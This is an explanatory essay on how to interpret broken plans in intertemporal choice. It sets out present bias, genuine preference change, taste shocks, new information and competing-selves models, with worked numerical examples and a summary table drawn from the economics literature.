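# Present Bias or Changed Preferences: How to Read a Broken Plan

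## One broken plan and its possible explanations

Intertemporal choice is the branch of economics and psychology that deals with decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as saving, dieting or starting a tedious piece of work. People often make these decisions twice, once when they plan and again when the day comes. Someone who picks one option in advance and the other on the day has made a *preference reversal*.

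A broken plan has several possible explanations. The person may have a *present bias*, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever happens now over anything at a later date. Their preferences may have changed. Their circumstances or information may have changed, for example because a bill or a piece of news arrived. Or the early and late choices may come from different selves within the person, each with its own aims. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf, such as a doctor, a pension scheme or a designer of software that infers what people want from their behaviour, has to choose among these explanations. There is a case for holding people to their plans if the cause is present bias, but if they have changed their minds, this enforces a wish they no longer have.

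### Strotz's question

The modern discussion starts with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today, and asked whether that person would keep to it if free to reconsider later. He assumed that the person's expectations about future desires and means had all come true. He concluded that even then, people will generally abandon the plan.

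The reason lies in how people weigh the future. Economists measure how good a period is for someone by its *utility*, and the standard model, exponential discounting, adds up utilities like this:

U = u(now) + δ·u(1 period ahead) + δ²·u(2 periods ahead) + δ³·u(3 periods ahead) + …

Here U is the value today of the whole stream, u is the utility of a single period, and δ (delta) is a discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each further period of delay multiplies utility by the same δ. Strotz proved that when the weight on a date depends on how far off it is, this constant rate is the only kind of discounting under which people always confirm their earlier plans. In his example, someone in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as it will be in 1957, so the person has no reason to change the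 plan when 1957 arrives. With any other pattern, the relative weights shift as the dates come closer.

Weights tied to calendar dates do not cause plans to break. Strotz's example was champagne on September 26. If someone values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if he values it less because it is far off, its weight will probably grow.

The usual model of present bias changes the standard formula in one place:

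U = u(now) + β × [δ·u(1 period ahead) + δ²·u(2 periods ahead) + δ³·u(3 periods ahead) + …]

This is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The new term β (beta), which also lies between 0 and 1, multiplies everything after the present once, however far off it is, while δ still applies period by period. When β equals 1, the formula is exponential discounting again. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, Ericson and Laibson (2018) trace the formula to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968 on how one generation weighs the next, and note that estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. The reversal happens because the relative weight of two neighbouring periods changes. While both are in the future, the later one has δ times the weight of the earlier one. Once the earlier one becomes the present, the later one has only βδ times its weight.

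### Four people who take the $100

In week 0, Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan each choose between $100 in week 4 and $110 in week 5. All of them choose the $110. In week 4 they can choose again, and all of them take the $100. For simplicity, suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility in the week it arrives.

Ann is present-biased, with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. In week 0 both payments are in the future, so she values them at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.9 × 110 = 99, and plans to wait for the $110. In week 4 the $100 is immediate and counts in full, while the $110 is still worth 99 to her. She therefore takes the $100, even though her β and δ have not changed.

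Ben discounts exponentially, with no present bias, at a weekly factor of 0.95. In week 0, he values the later payment at 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, measured from week 4, against 100 for the earlier one. Over the next month he becomes less patient about both near and distant payoffs, and his factor settles at 0.85. He now values the later payment at 93.5.

Carol is patient throughout and values a dollar next week as much as a dollar today. In week 4 she gets an unexpected bill for $100, with a $20 late fee, and has no cash or credit to pay it. Taking the $100 now is worth $120 to her because it also saves her the fee, while waiting is worth $110.

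Dan is just as patient and gets no bill, but in week 4 he hears a credible report that the payer may close down within days. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that next week's money will never come, so the $110 is worth 0.9 × $110 = $99 to him.

The recorded choices are the same for all four. Asking them in week 0 to choose between $100 that day and $110 a week later would have separated Ann from the other three. Ann would have taken the $100, because she values the later $110 at only $99. Ben would have waited, because he values it at $104.50. Carol and Dan would also have waited, since they had not yet had a bill or bad news. Ben could then be identified by asking all four in week 4 about payments in weeks 8 and 9, because only his impatience extends to distant dates.

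| Question | Ann (present bias) | Ben (lasting change) | Carol (bill) | Dan (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0: $100 in week 4 or $110 in week 5? | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| Week 0: $100 today or $110 in a week? | takes $100 | waits | waits | waits |
| Week 4: $100 today or $110 in a week? | takes $100 | takes $100 | takes $100 | takes $100 |
| Week 4: $100 in week 8 or $110 in week 9? | waits | takes $100 | waits | waits |

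Ann and Dan are hard to tell apart. Dan faces a single one-in-ten risk to every future payment, which multiplies the value of each one by 0.9, just as Ann's β does. No question about dollars and dates asked in week 4 can distinguish them, so only their answers from week 0 show the difference.

The example also simplifies by treating money as if it were utility. Ericson and Laibson credit Frank Ramsey with the first clear statement of the difference, in 1928: someone who can borrow and lend freely will trade dollars across time at the market rate, however impatient they are for pleasure. Ten per cent a week is far above any ordinary market rate (a dollar growing that fast would be worth about $142 after a year). So if Ann can borrow, she should take the $110 and borrow in the meantime. Her choice of the $100 is evidence about β only if she cannot borrow and spends money when it comes. *Measuring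 Time Preferences*, a 2020 review by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, concludes that factors other than time preference partly drive people's choices between sums of money at different dates.

Carol's case is common, at least where people are poor. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, followed 1,013 households in Mali for three weeks, each week offering them a choice between money now and money later and recording their finances. Choices moved with savings and with shocks to income and expenses. Households were more impatient in weeks when they spent more, a pattern driven by adverse events and by spending on food and necessities. Dean and Sautmann conclude that an individual reversal over money can result from a financial shock and does not in general indicate time inconsistency. The finding is about poor households with little access to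 credit, and the effect should be weaker where people have savings to fall back on.

Choices about effort avoid some of this, since people can't borrow time as they can money. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most would put the work off if asked on the morning of April 1. With δ at 1, this reversal requires a β below 7/8. The example comes from introspection, not an experiment, and a bad cold on April 1 could also explain the delay, just as the bill could explain Carol's broken plan.

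### Knowing one's own bias

Ann may or may not foresee how she will choose in week 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people *sophisticated* if they know exactly how their later selves will choose, and *naive* if they expect those later selves to share their present preferences. A naive Ann believes in week 0 that she will wait in week 4. A sophisticated Ann foresees that she will take the $100. In week 0, that option is worth $90 to her and waiting is worth $99, so she would pay up to $9 then for an arrangement that removed the choice, which economists call a *commitment device*.

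Most real cases probably fall in between. Ericson and Laibson describe an intermediate version in which a person knows about the bias but underestimates it, and so expects a β higher than the true one. Whether the mistake matters depends on the amounts on offer. Here the dividing line is 100/110, or about 0.909. If Ann believes her β will be 0.905, she slightly overestimates it but still correctly predicts that she will break the plan. If she believes it will be 0.92, she expects to keep the plan and is as surprised as if she were fully naive. Someone whose true β is 0.95 would keep the plan, since 0.95 × 110 is more than 100, and their choices here would not reveal the bias.

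### The assumption that does the work

*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) makes precise when we can infer present bias from a broken plan, by separating three properties that earlier writers had tended to conflate. Here (x, t+a) is a payment of x dollars in week t+a, where a is the delay in weeks, and ≽ₜ means "ranks at least as high as" when the person answers in week t.

- **Stationarity** is a property of the answers on a single date. Moving both payments forward or back by the same amount leaves their ranking alone: (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, s+a) ≽ₜ (y, s+b).
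- **Time invariance** compares answers on different dates to questions with the same delays. If $110 in a week beats $100 today in January, it does so in March: (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, s+a) ≽ₛ (y, s+b).
- **Time consistency** compares answers on different dates about the same dated payments: (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, t+a) ≽ₛ (y, t+b).

Any two of these imply the third. Each proof takes two steps and applies to payments that are still in the future on both dates.

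Suppose stationarity and time invariance hold. Then (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b) is equivalent, by invariance, to (x, s+a) ≽ₛ (y, s+b), which is equivalent, by stationarity in week s, to (x, t+a) ≽ₛ (y, t+b). The equivalence of the first and last statements is time consistency.

If time invariance and time consistency both hold, preferences are stationary. When (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b), invariance implies (x, s+a) ≽ₛ (y, s+b), and consistency then implies the same ranking in week t, (x, s+a) ≽ₜ (y, s+b).

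Stationarity and time consistency together imply time invariance. If (x, t+a) ≽ₜ (y, t+b), then time consistency gives (x, t+a) ≽ₛ (y, t+b), and stationarity in week s then gives (x, s+a) ≽ₛ (y, s+b).

A broken plan violates time consistency, so stationarity and time invariance cannot both hold, but the broken plan alone does not show which of them failed. In week 4 the person preferred $100 immediately to $110 a week later. If invariance holds, they would have made the same choice in week 0 between $100 that day and $110 a week later. Yet in week 0 they preferred to wait for the $110 when the payments were four and five weeks away. They were therefore impatient about the present and patient about the future on the same day, which is Ann's pattern. Without invariance, this conclusion does not follow. Ben's preferences, for example, are stationary on every date, but he breaks his plan because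 they change over time. Halevy observes that most of the literature had assumed invariance without stating it. Among the students he asked the same questions twice, about half of those with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences, as Ben does.

The extra question from week 0 can also mislead in the other direction. Halevy considers a student who takes $100 today over $110 in a week because he does not yet trust the experimenter. He expects that if the money is still on offer in four weeks, waiting one more week will be safe. He looks present-biased in week 0, but in week 4 he does what he said he would.

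The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time invariance can fail even when a person's underlying tastes stay the same. He describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but never two days running. This person had none yesterday and expects to have some in nine days. They want wine today but not in ten days, and when the tenth day comes they still do not want it. They have not broken a plan, and their underlying taste for wine has not changed, but stationarity and invariance both fail because the value of a glass depends on what comes before and after. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's framework implicitly assumes that the value of an outcome on one date is independent of outcomes on other dates, though Halevy denies making this assumption in a footnote.

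This affects how we can interpret the proof but not its validity, since the proof holds for any rankings that satisfy the definitions. A failure of invariance shows that something relevant differs between the two dates, but the cause could as easily be drinking wine the night before or having an empty bank account as a change of mind.

### What counts as a change of preference

Carol's bill is a *taste shock*, a passing change in circumstances or state that alters what is best at that moment. Hunger is another standard example. Dan has *new information*. He still wants the most money he can expect to receive, but he has learned something about how to get it. Ben has a *genuine preference change*, a lasting change in how a person ranks fully described outcomes that is not caused by delay, a passing state or new facts.

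Whether Carol has reversed herself depends on what counts as a full description of the outcomes. If "$100 in week 4" is the whole description, she has. If the outcomes are "$100 in a week when I owe a bill I cannot otherwise pay" and "$110 a week too late to pay it", her ranking never changed, and she would have given the same ranking in week 0 if asked. Ericson and Laibson define consistency by comparing what a person prefers at the two dates *given the same state of affairs*, and they count a twisted ankle on the day of a planned run as part of the state. They suggest applying this definition by asking people in advance what they would like to choose under a given condition, on the understanding that the answer does not bind them. Halevy's definition uses observed choices and deliberately leaves out their causes, so Carol is time-inconsistent by his definition but not by theirs. Neither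 definition is wrong, but they should not be mixed.

The conditional question can be pushed too far. If "I have become less patient" may count as part of the state, Ben is consistent too. So is Ann, because her state in week 4 includes the fact that the money is now within reach. No broken plan would then count as inconsistent. The definition of genuine preference change avoids this by separating such change from the effects of delay, passing states and facts. It does not specify how long a change must last, though, so a month of hunger or a month of grief is hard to classify.

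Economists have tended to treat Dan's explanation as the only one. According to Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, standard rational choice theory takes a person's fundamental preferences as fixed and attributes every change in their choices to learning. They argue that this leaves out changes that come from experience or a psychological shift. In their model, an option has many features, only some of which motivate the person, and preferences change when the set of motivating features does. Dietrich's later paper *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics* (2012; abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'preference change'*) lists the time discount rate among the traits that experience changes, along with a taste for Mozart, which grows with listening. The theory therefore allows for a change like Ben's falling discount factor, but it is not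 evidence of how often or how quickly discount rates change.

Strotz himself allowed that preferences can change. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that upbringing corrects this in two ways. Some people learn to plan consistently although their underlying discounting stays the same, and they occasionally lapse into splurges and binges. The tastes of others change, so that discounting at a constant rate becomes natural to them. An observer may be unable to tell the two groups apart for years.

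More recent work considers Carol and Dan together. In *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) return to Strotz's question but drop his proviso. They allow for people to have random taste shocks and learn things between the plan and the choice, and ask what an analyst can then infer from the revisions. Strotz could set surprises aside because he was writing about an imagined consumer, but anyone who studies real people has to show that there were none or that they do not matter.

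The remaining explanation, *competing selves*, conflicts with the others less than it first appears to. Strotz wrote that the individual over time "is an infinity of individuals", and that a man drops yesterday's plan because he is today a different person, with the old discount function shifted forward in time. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that researchers have settled on this as a modelling strategy, treating the person at each moment as a separate agent who controls present behaviour and must leave the rest to later selves. The calculations for these successive selves are the same as those for Ann, so her choices can't confirm or refute the idea that the Ann of week 4 is another agent. The idea may still matter a good deal in deciding whose wishes deserve respect.

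The case is different when the selves exist at the same time, as in models where a far-sighted planner struggles with a short-sighted doer. Ericson and Laibson find it unclear whether such a person's preferences are consistent. The planner's usually are, once the model accounts for the effort of restraining the doer, but they write that it would be odd to call the whole set of preferences consistent when its parts disagree. On that view, Ann could be a steady planner who found in week 4 that restraining the doer took too much effort. That effort may vary with tiredness or hunger, in which case the competing-selves reading of her broken plan starts to resemble the taste-shock reading of Carol's.

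## Models of bias, competing selves and changing tastes

### A game between successive selves

If each self controls only the present, a plan doesn't bind later selves. Strotz compared this to a family of brothers living off an estate. The oldest brother divides the proceeds each year, and each year the oldest dies. The brother in charge can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, an example of what Strotz called precommitment. Or he can be extra generous to his favourites now, knowing they will fall out of favour later. That is closer to what Strotz called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

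In Phelps and Pollak's version of this game, the players were successive generations. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson applied the game to a single consumer, whose selves at different times are the players and who can keep wealth in an asset that takes a period to sell. A sophisticated consumer likes the delay because the self who wants to spend the money can't get it in time. Laibson concluded that easier credit could lower saving by removing this protection.

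Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a paper about inferring what people want from how they act, give an example small enough to work by hand. Joining a gym costs 1. A member can then exercise, which costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one period later, or go home and get nothing. The person gives a payoff t periods away a weight of 1/(1+t), so it counts in full now, half as much next period and a third as much the period after. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, a smoother relative of the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Joining and then exercising has a different value at each date:

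Before joining: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

At the gym: −16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Staying out is worth 0, and so is going home once the fee is in the past. The plan to join and exercise therefore looks good at the start and bad at the gym. What happens next depends on the kind of agent:

- A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it whatever she later prefers. She joins and exercises.
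- A naive agent joins because she expects to exercise, then goes home. She has paid 1 for nothing.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home, so she never joins.

Exponential discounters keep their plans, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents behave identically if they discount exponentially, as Skalse and Abate prove. The reversal also occurs under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With δ = 1, joining looks worthwhile if −1 + 14β is above 0, and exercising looks bad on the day if −16 + 30β is below 0, so any β between about 0.07 and 0.53 produces the reversal.

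The sophisticated agent would welcome a fine for going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worse than going home by 1, so any fine above 1 would make her stay. She would never have to pay it, and joining would be worth 1 to her instead of nothing. The resolute agent would exercise without a fine, and the naive agent wrongly expects that she would too, so neither sees a need for one.

Resolute choice differs from naive and sophisticated choice because the resolute agent exercises when she would rather go home, and the definition doesn't explain how she manages it. Her behaviour also depends on her history. If she had woken up one morning as a gym member with no earlier plan, she would go home like everyone else. Naive and sophisticated agents can act the same way in a given situation however they came to be in it. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of agent best describes real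 people.

### What foresight changes

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that knowing about one's bias helps in some cases and not in others, depending on whether the unpleasant part or the pleasant part comes first. In their example, a cinema shows a film on each of four successive Saturdays, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a student who must skip one of them to write a report. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever he writes it. The example assumes that β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

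Without present bias, the student would write the report in week 1 and skip the mediocre film. The naive student compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and puts the report off. He does the same in week 2, when he compares 5 with half of 8, and in week 3, when he compares 8 with half of 13, so he misses the best film. The sophisticated student works backwards from week 3, when he knows he would delay. Putting the report off in week 2 would therefore mean missing the best film, which in week 2 feels like a loss of 6.5. That is worse than losing 5, so he will write the report in week 2. Knowing this, he sees the mediocre film in week 1.

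Now suppose that he has no report to write but has a coupon for only one film. The naive student skips the first two films, expecting to hold out for the best, but gives in and sees the great one in week 3. The sophisticated student knows that in week 3 he would give in too. In week 2, then, he would be choosing between 5 now and half of 8 later, so he would also give in then. That leaves him choosing in week 1 between 3 now and half of 5 later, and he uses his coupon on the mediocre film. In week 1 he would commit himself to the best film if he could, since it is worth 6.5 to him even then, but without a commitment device his foresight leaves him worse off than the naive student.

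A slight bias can also do great damage if the situation repeats. A naive person who keeps putting off an unpleasant task loses a little each time and never foresees the total. When the task is pleasant, the sophisticated person is at risk, through the same kind of unravelling as in the coupon example. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that experience reliably cures naivety, since people can know that their projects always run late and still be optimistic about the current one.

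The same paper contains a test for time inconsistency that works on naive people, who don't buy commitment devices. A task can be done on one of three dates. Doing it on the first has no cost and brings a later reward of 1, doing it on the second has a cost of 5 and brings 8, and doing it on the third has a cost of 1 and brings nothing. With β at 1/2, the naive person waits on the first date because the second looks better (half of 3 is more than half of 1). On the second date, the cost of 5 is immediate and the reward feels like 4, so waiting again looks better. They end up with a cost of 1 and no reward, when they could have had a reward of 1 at no cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that nobody with time-consistent preferences would do this, even if their discount rate varied from period to period. But a time-consistent person could end up with the same result if the task turned out on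 the second date to be much harder than expected.

Skalse and Abate show that a single game of this kind can have two sophisticated solutions with different values, so knowing someone's β and degree of foresight may not be enough to predict what they will do.

In other situations the model makes a single prediction, but spending alone doesn't reveal the bias. Suppose someone has $120 to spend over three periods, gets logarithmic utility from spending, and has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. She plans to spend 60, then 30, then 30. In the second period she splits the remaining 60 into 40 and 20 instead. A sophisticated version of her foresees this change, but with logarithmic utility her best first step is still to spend 60, so she also spends 60, 40 and 20. Someone with fixed tastes who weights the three dates 3, 2 and 1 and never revises her plan spends the same amounts. Only a record of the original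 plan would show a difference.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find wider conditions under which this happens. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Time Preferences*, cites a related result by Robert Barro that a quasi-hyperbolic consumer with logarithmic utility makes spending decisions that look just like those of an exponential discounter.

The phrase "changing tastes" can mislead in this literature. Selden and Wei say that someone's tastes have changed if, holding fixed what they have already consumed, they rank what is left differently at the two dates. That definition covers both genuine preference change and present bias, as in Ann's case.

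### Selves that exist at the same time

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin introduced the planner and the doer in 1981, when they compared a person to a firm in which a planner employs a series of doers. The planner can make indulgence less enjoyable, for instance through guilt, but this takes effort. She can also impose rules that limit what the doers can do, such as a ban on borrowing or a pension contribution deducted from pay before they can spend it. A plan breaks when the planner has no rule in place and holding the doer back would take too much effort.

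*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) turns the idea into a model that is easier to solve than the game between dated selves. As Dean sets it out, a long-run self moves first in each period and chooses an amount of self-control, which changes what the short-run self enjoys. The short-run self then does whatever it likes best. Self-control lowers utility, so the long-run self weighs the benefit of better behaviour against that loss. The two-player game reduces to a single person maximising a discounted sum of utility, minus the utility lost to self-control.

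So far this could be a redescription of present bias, and in some settings it comes close. Dean works through a saver with logarithmic utility who would like to spend everything at once. The cost of control is λ (lambda) times the utility she gives up by not doing so. She saves the same fraction of her wealth in every period:

fraction saved = δ / (1 + (1 − δ)λ)

With δ = 0.95 and no temptation (λ = 0), she saves 95 per cent of her wealth each period and spends the rest. With λ = 2, she saves about 86 per cent. But a person with no temptation and a δ of 0.864 would save the same share, so you can't tell from her saving record whether she is tempted or less patient.

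The dual-self model also links two behaviours that present bias alone would leave unconnected. Fudenberg and Levine use it to explain experiments in which people with more on their minds find temptation harder to resist. The quasi-hyperbolic formula has no term for mental load. One could let β fall whenever someone is distracted, but that adds the finding to the formula after the fact, whereas the dual-self model's cost of self-control gives a reason for it. Fudenberg and Levine also use the model to explain why people turn down small gambles that their wealth could easily absorb. According to Dean's summary, people compare a small win with their current spending, because they will consume it straight away, and a large win with their total wealth, because they will save most of it.

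Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, report a problem with the standard version of the model, in which the short-run self cares only about the current period. The results are far too sensitive to exactly when decisions happen, and even to adding periods in which nobody does anything. They solve this by letting the short-run self look some way ahead. They also add a mental resource that depends on how much self-control the person has used recently, so that resisting something now can affect how hard it is to resist the next thing. This is testable, though it also makes the model more flexible and so harder to refute.

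The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead describes a person's interests as bargaining with one another over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin trace this bargaining to the disagreements people have with themselves about when to do something. In Ainslie's account, people often treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the periods are days, and the gym member at the door, for whom exercising now is worth −1, will face the same choice in a week. Viewed from today, next week's session is worth −16/8 + 30/9, or about 1.33. If she thinks she will repeat next week whatever she does today, she is choosing between both sessions and neither. Together the sessions are worth about 0.33, so she exercises.

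The arithmetic works with quasi-hyperbolic discounting too. Ainslie adds the link between the choices. In the simplest versions of the game between selves, next week's self decides on the merits, whatever happened today. If people treat their choices as precedents, they should be more patient when choosing for a whole series at once, and one lapse should do more than its direct harm, because it changes what they expect of themselves. Treating choices as precedents would also explain how someone could be resolute. The weakness is that the belief that today's choice affects later ones has to be true, or at least stable. If next week's self would go home regardless, today's effort rests on a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people draw such inferences about themselves, but think that much of the logic remains to be worked out.

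### One self that pays to resist

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do away with the second self altogether. Their decision-maker has one stable set of preferences, but these are preferences over menus as well as meals. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, and she knows that at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She values a menu A like this:

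U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how good an option is when she is committed to it, and v is how tempting it is. She chooses the meal with the highest u + v. The second term is the v of the most tempting meal on the menu, and the cost of self-control is that value minus the v of the meal she eats.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her. A restaurant with both dishes is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because she still orders the vegetarian dish (10 against 7) but has to put up with the craving. A restaurant with only hamburgers is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. She would therefore give up as much as 3 to have the hamburger taken off the menu, even though she wasn't going to order it.

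The dated-selves models don't predict that someone will pay to remove an option she would resist. Ann paid to remove one she would otherwise have taken. In these models, if a sophisticated person faces a single later choice and knows that her later self will pick the vegetarian dish, it makes no difference to her whether the hamburger is available. Paying to remove it would be evidence that the temptation itself makes her worse off, provided she is sure she would resist. If her craving varies and she only thinks she will probably resist, she could just be paying to protect herself against a day when she would give in.

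A stronger craving reverses her choice. If the hamburger's v is 8, its total is 12, which is more than 10, so she orders it. The mixed menu is now worth 12 − 8 = 4, no better than a hamburger restaurant. Gul and Pesendorfer show that when self-control is impossibly hard, so that she always gives in, she behaves as in Strotz's model, but the interpretation differs. They say that her preferences never changed and that she is plainly better off without the temptation, whereas in Strotz's model removing it helps one self and harms another.

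Their result depends on an assumption they call set betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu must fall somewhere between the two. This follows if only the most tempting item matters. At a buffet, though, each extra dish could make resisting harder, so the combined menu could be worse than either one. Gul and Pesendorfer mention this case but set it aside to stay close to the standard theory. In *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption excludes plausible forms of temptation and propose weaker conditions in its place.

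People may also not know in the morning what will be best for them at lunchtime. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, extends the model to someone who expects temptation but is also unsure what is best. Such a person has reasons both to remove options and to keep them. Strotz thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so someone with no interest in commitment may still face temptation.

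### Tastes that respond to experience

In the models so far, the temptation is there from the start. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) is about tastes that grow. Utility depends on current consumption c and on a stock S built up from past consumption, which fades over time:

S(next period) = (1 − d) × S(now) + c(now)

where d is the share of the stock that fades each period. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall but increases the benefit of consuming a little more. Smoking today therefore leads to more smoking tomorrow. Becker and Murphy's consumer discounts exponentially and sees all this coming.

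Growing consumption is therefore not a broken plan, since someone who smokes five cigarettes a day this year and ten a day next year may have intended to. In the model, people reverse their plans only after a surprise, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, that makes smoking more attractive. The model also predicts that people will cut down today if they hear that prices will rise next year, because a habit is less worth building up if it will be more expensive to keep. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that models of this kind rule out self-control problems by assumption. They expect that a present-biased but sophisticated person might instead avoid a drug altogether, knowing they could not use it in moderation. A permanent price rise could even lead such a person to buy more, because the high price protects them from becoming addicted later.

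As with Carol's bill, whether the smoker's preferences have changed depends on whether S counts as part of the outcome, but S can stay high for years.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's model of addiction (2004) centres on cues rather than a growing taste for the drug. In the model, people are usually in a "cold" state, in which they choose according to stable preferences, but cues such as a place, a smell or an old friend can push them into a "hot" state, in which they use the drug whatever they prefer. The chance of entering the hot state depends on past use and on how they live, which they can control. Reversals should therefore follow cues. Ann takes immediate money whenever someone offers it, but Bernheim and Rangel's addict can walk past an open bar and relapse after hearing a particular song. In the cold state, the addict will pay to avoid cues, for instance by moving to another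 neighbourhood or entering a clinic.

In all these models, the person who breaks a plan has either given in or adjusted to a surprise. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's model of *projection bias* (2003) puts the mistake in the plan. People know that their tastes will vary with their state, but they underestimate by how much. In the simplest version, someone in state s who predicts their utility in a later state s′ mixes up the two:

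predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s′) + α × u(c, s)

When α (alpha) is 0, the person forecasts their future tastes correctly, and when it is 1, they expect to feel then as they do now. Suppose a burger is worth 10 and a salad 8 to a hungry person, a burger is worth 2 and a salad 4 to a full person, and α is 0.6. Someone who has just eaten and is ordering for a time when they will be hungry predicts a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 for the burger and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 for the salad. They order the salad, but when the time comes they want the burger.

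To an onlooker this looks like weakness of will, but in the model the later choice is correct and the forecast was wrong. Swapping the states distinguishes projection bias from present bias. Someone who is hungry and ordering for a time when they will be full predicts 6.8 for the burger and 6.4 for the salad. They order the burger and later want the salad. Present bias makes people switch towards the option that is rewarding immediately, whereas projection bias can make them switch in either direction, depending on how they felt when they planned. Projection bias also makes the habit model more worrying, since people who underestimate how a growing stock will affect them may become addicted without planning to.

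The table compares the models, assuming no surprises. "Commitment" means willingness to restrict one's own later choices.

| Model | The plan | The later choice | Demand for commitment | When the same situation recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated selves, naive | The best plan by today's weights; expects to keep it | Breaks the plan when the payoff or cost is immediate | None | Plans and breaks again, unless experience teaches otherwise |
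| Dated selves, sophisticated | The best plan that later selves will follow | As foreseen | Yes, to remove options they would take | Same choice each time; may give in early or act early |
| Resolute choice | The best plan as seen at the start | Keeps the plan against current preference | None needed | Depends on what they planned beforehand |
| Planner and doer; dual self | The best plan after allowing for the cost of control | Gives in when control costs too much | Yes, also to save effort | Varies with distraction and, in the 2012 version, recent self-control |
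| Bargaining interests | A rule for the whole series | Keeps the rule if a lapse would set a precedent | Some, though private rules can do the job | One lapse makes further lapses likelier |
| Temptation with self-control | Avoids tempting menus where possible | Resists at a cost, or gives in | Yes, even to remove options they would not choose | Same choice and same cost each time |
| Rational habit | Allows for the growing habit | As planned | None | Consumption shifts as the stock builds or fades |
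| Cue-triggered states | Made in the cold state | Breaks the plan after certain cues | Yes, including paying to avoid cues | Relapse follows cues and is likelier after heavy use |
| Projection bias | Leans towards tastes at the time of planning | Right for the moment, but may differ from the plan | None against the error itself, though they may bind themselves by mistake | Direction of the switch depends on the state at planning |

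## What choice data can prove in principle

Several of these models lead to the same broken plan, so evidence can favour one of them only if it contains something the others rule out. Researchers usually look for it with a *revision design*, a study in which people choose in advance and can then choose again when the day comes.

### A snack study and a population that imitates it

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a healthy snack (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts) for delivery at a set time a week later. When the researchers came back, they unexpectedly let everyone choose again. About 50 per cent had picked a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 per cent did so on the day, and most of those who switched went from healthy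 to unhealthy.

Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from present bias. In their illustration, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. A healthy snack yields 25 when eaten and 200 in the next period, and an unhealthy one yields 100 in each. On the day of eating, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. A week earlier, β multiplies the payoffs in both periods, so the healthy snack is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100.

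The study also varied hunger by having some people choose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and others just after lunch. As projection bias would predict, people who were hungry when they chose in advance picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week, which is evidence that passing states affect choices.

Strack and Taubinsky construct a population that has no present bias but produces the same percentages. On the day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged and craving something fresh. In that state, the healthy snack is worth 5 more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. A week ahead, 62 per cent of people know which state they will be in and 38 per cent don't.

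For someone who doesn't know, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average, so all of these people choose it in advance. Those who do know choose it only if they expect the craving. The totals are:

Healthy in advance: 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 ≈ 0.50

Healthy on the day: 0.20

About 30 per cent of the population switches from healthy to unhealthy, and nobody switches the other way. (The 2022 working paper gives 38 per cent, but a fifth of the uncertain group turn out to crave fruit and keep to their plan.) The uncertain people chose fruit in advance to avoid being stuck with a chocolate bar on a day when they didn't want one. The surprise second choice removed that risk.

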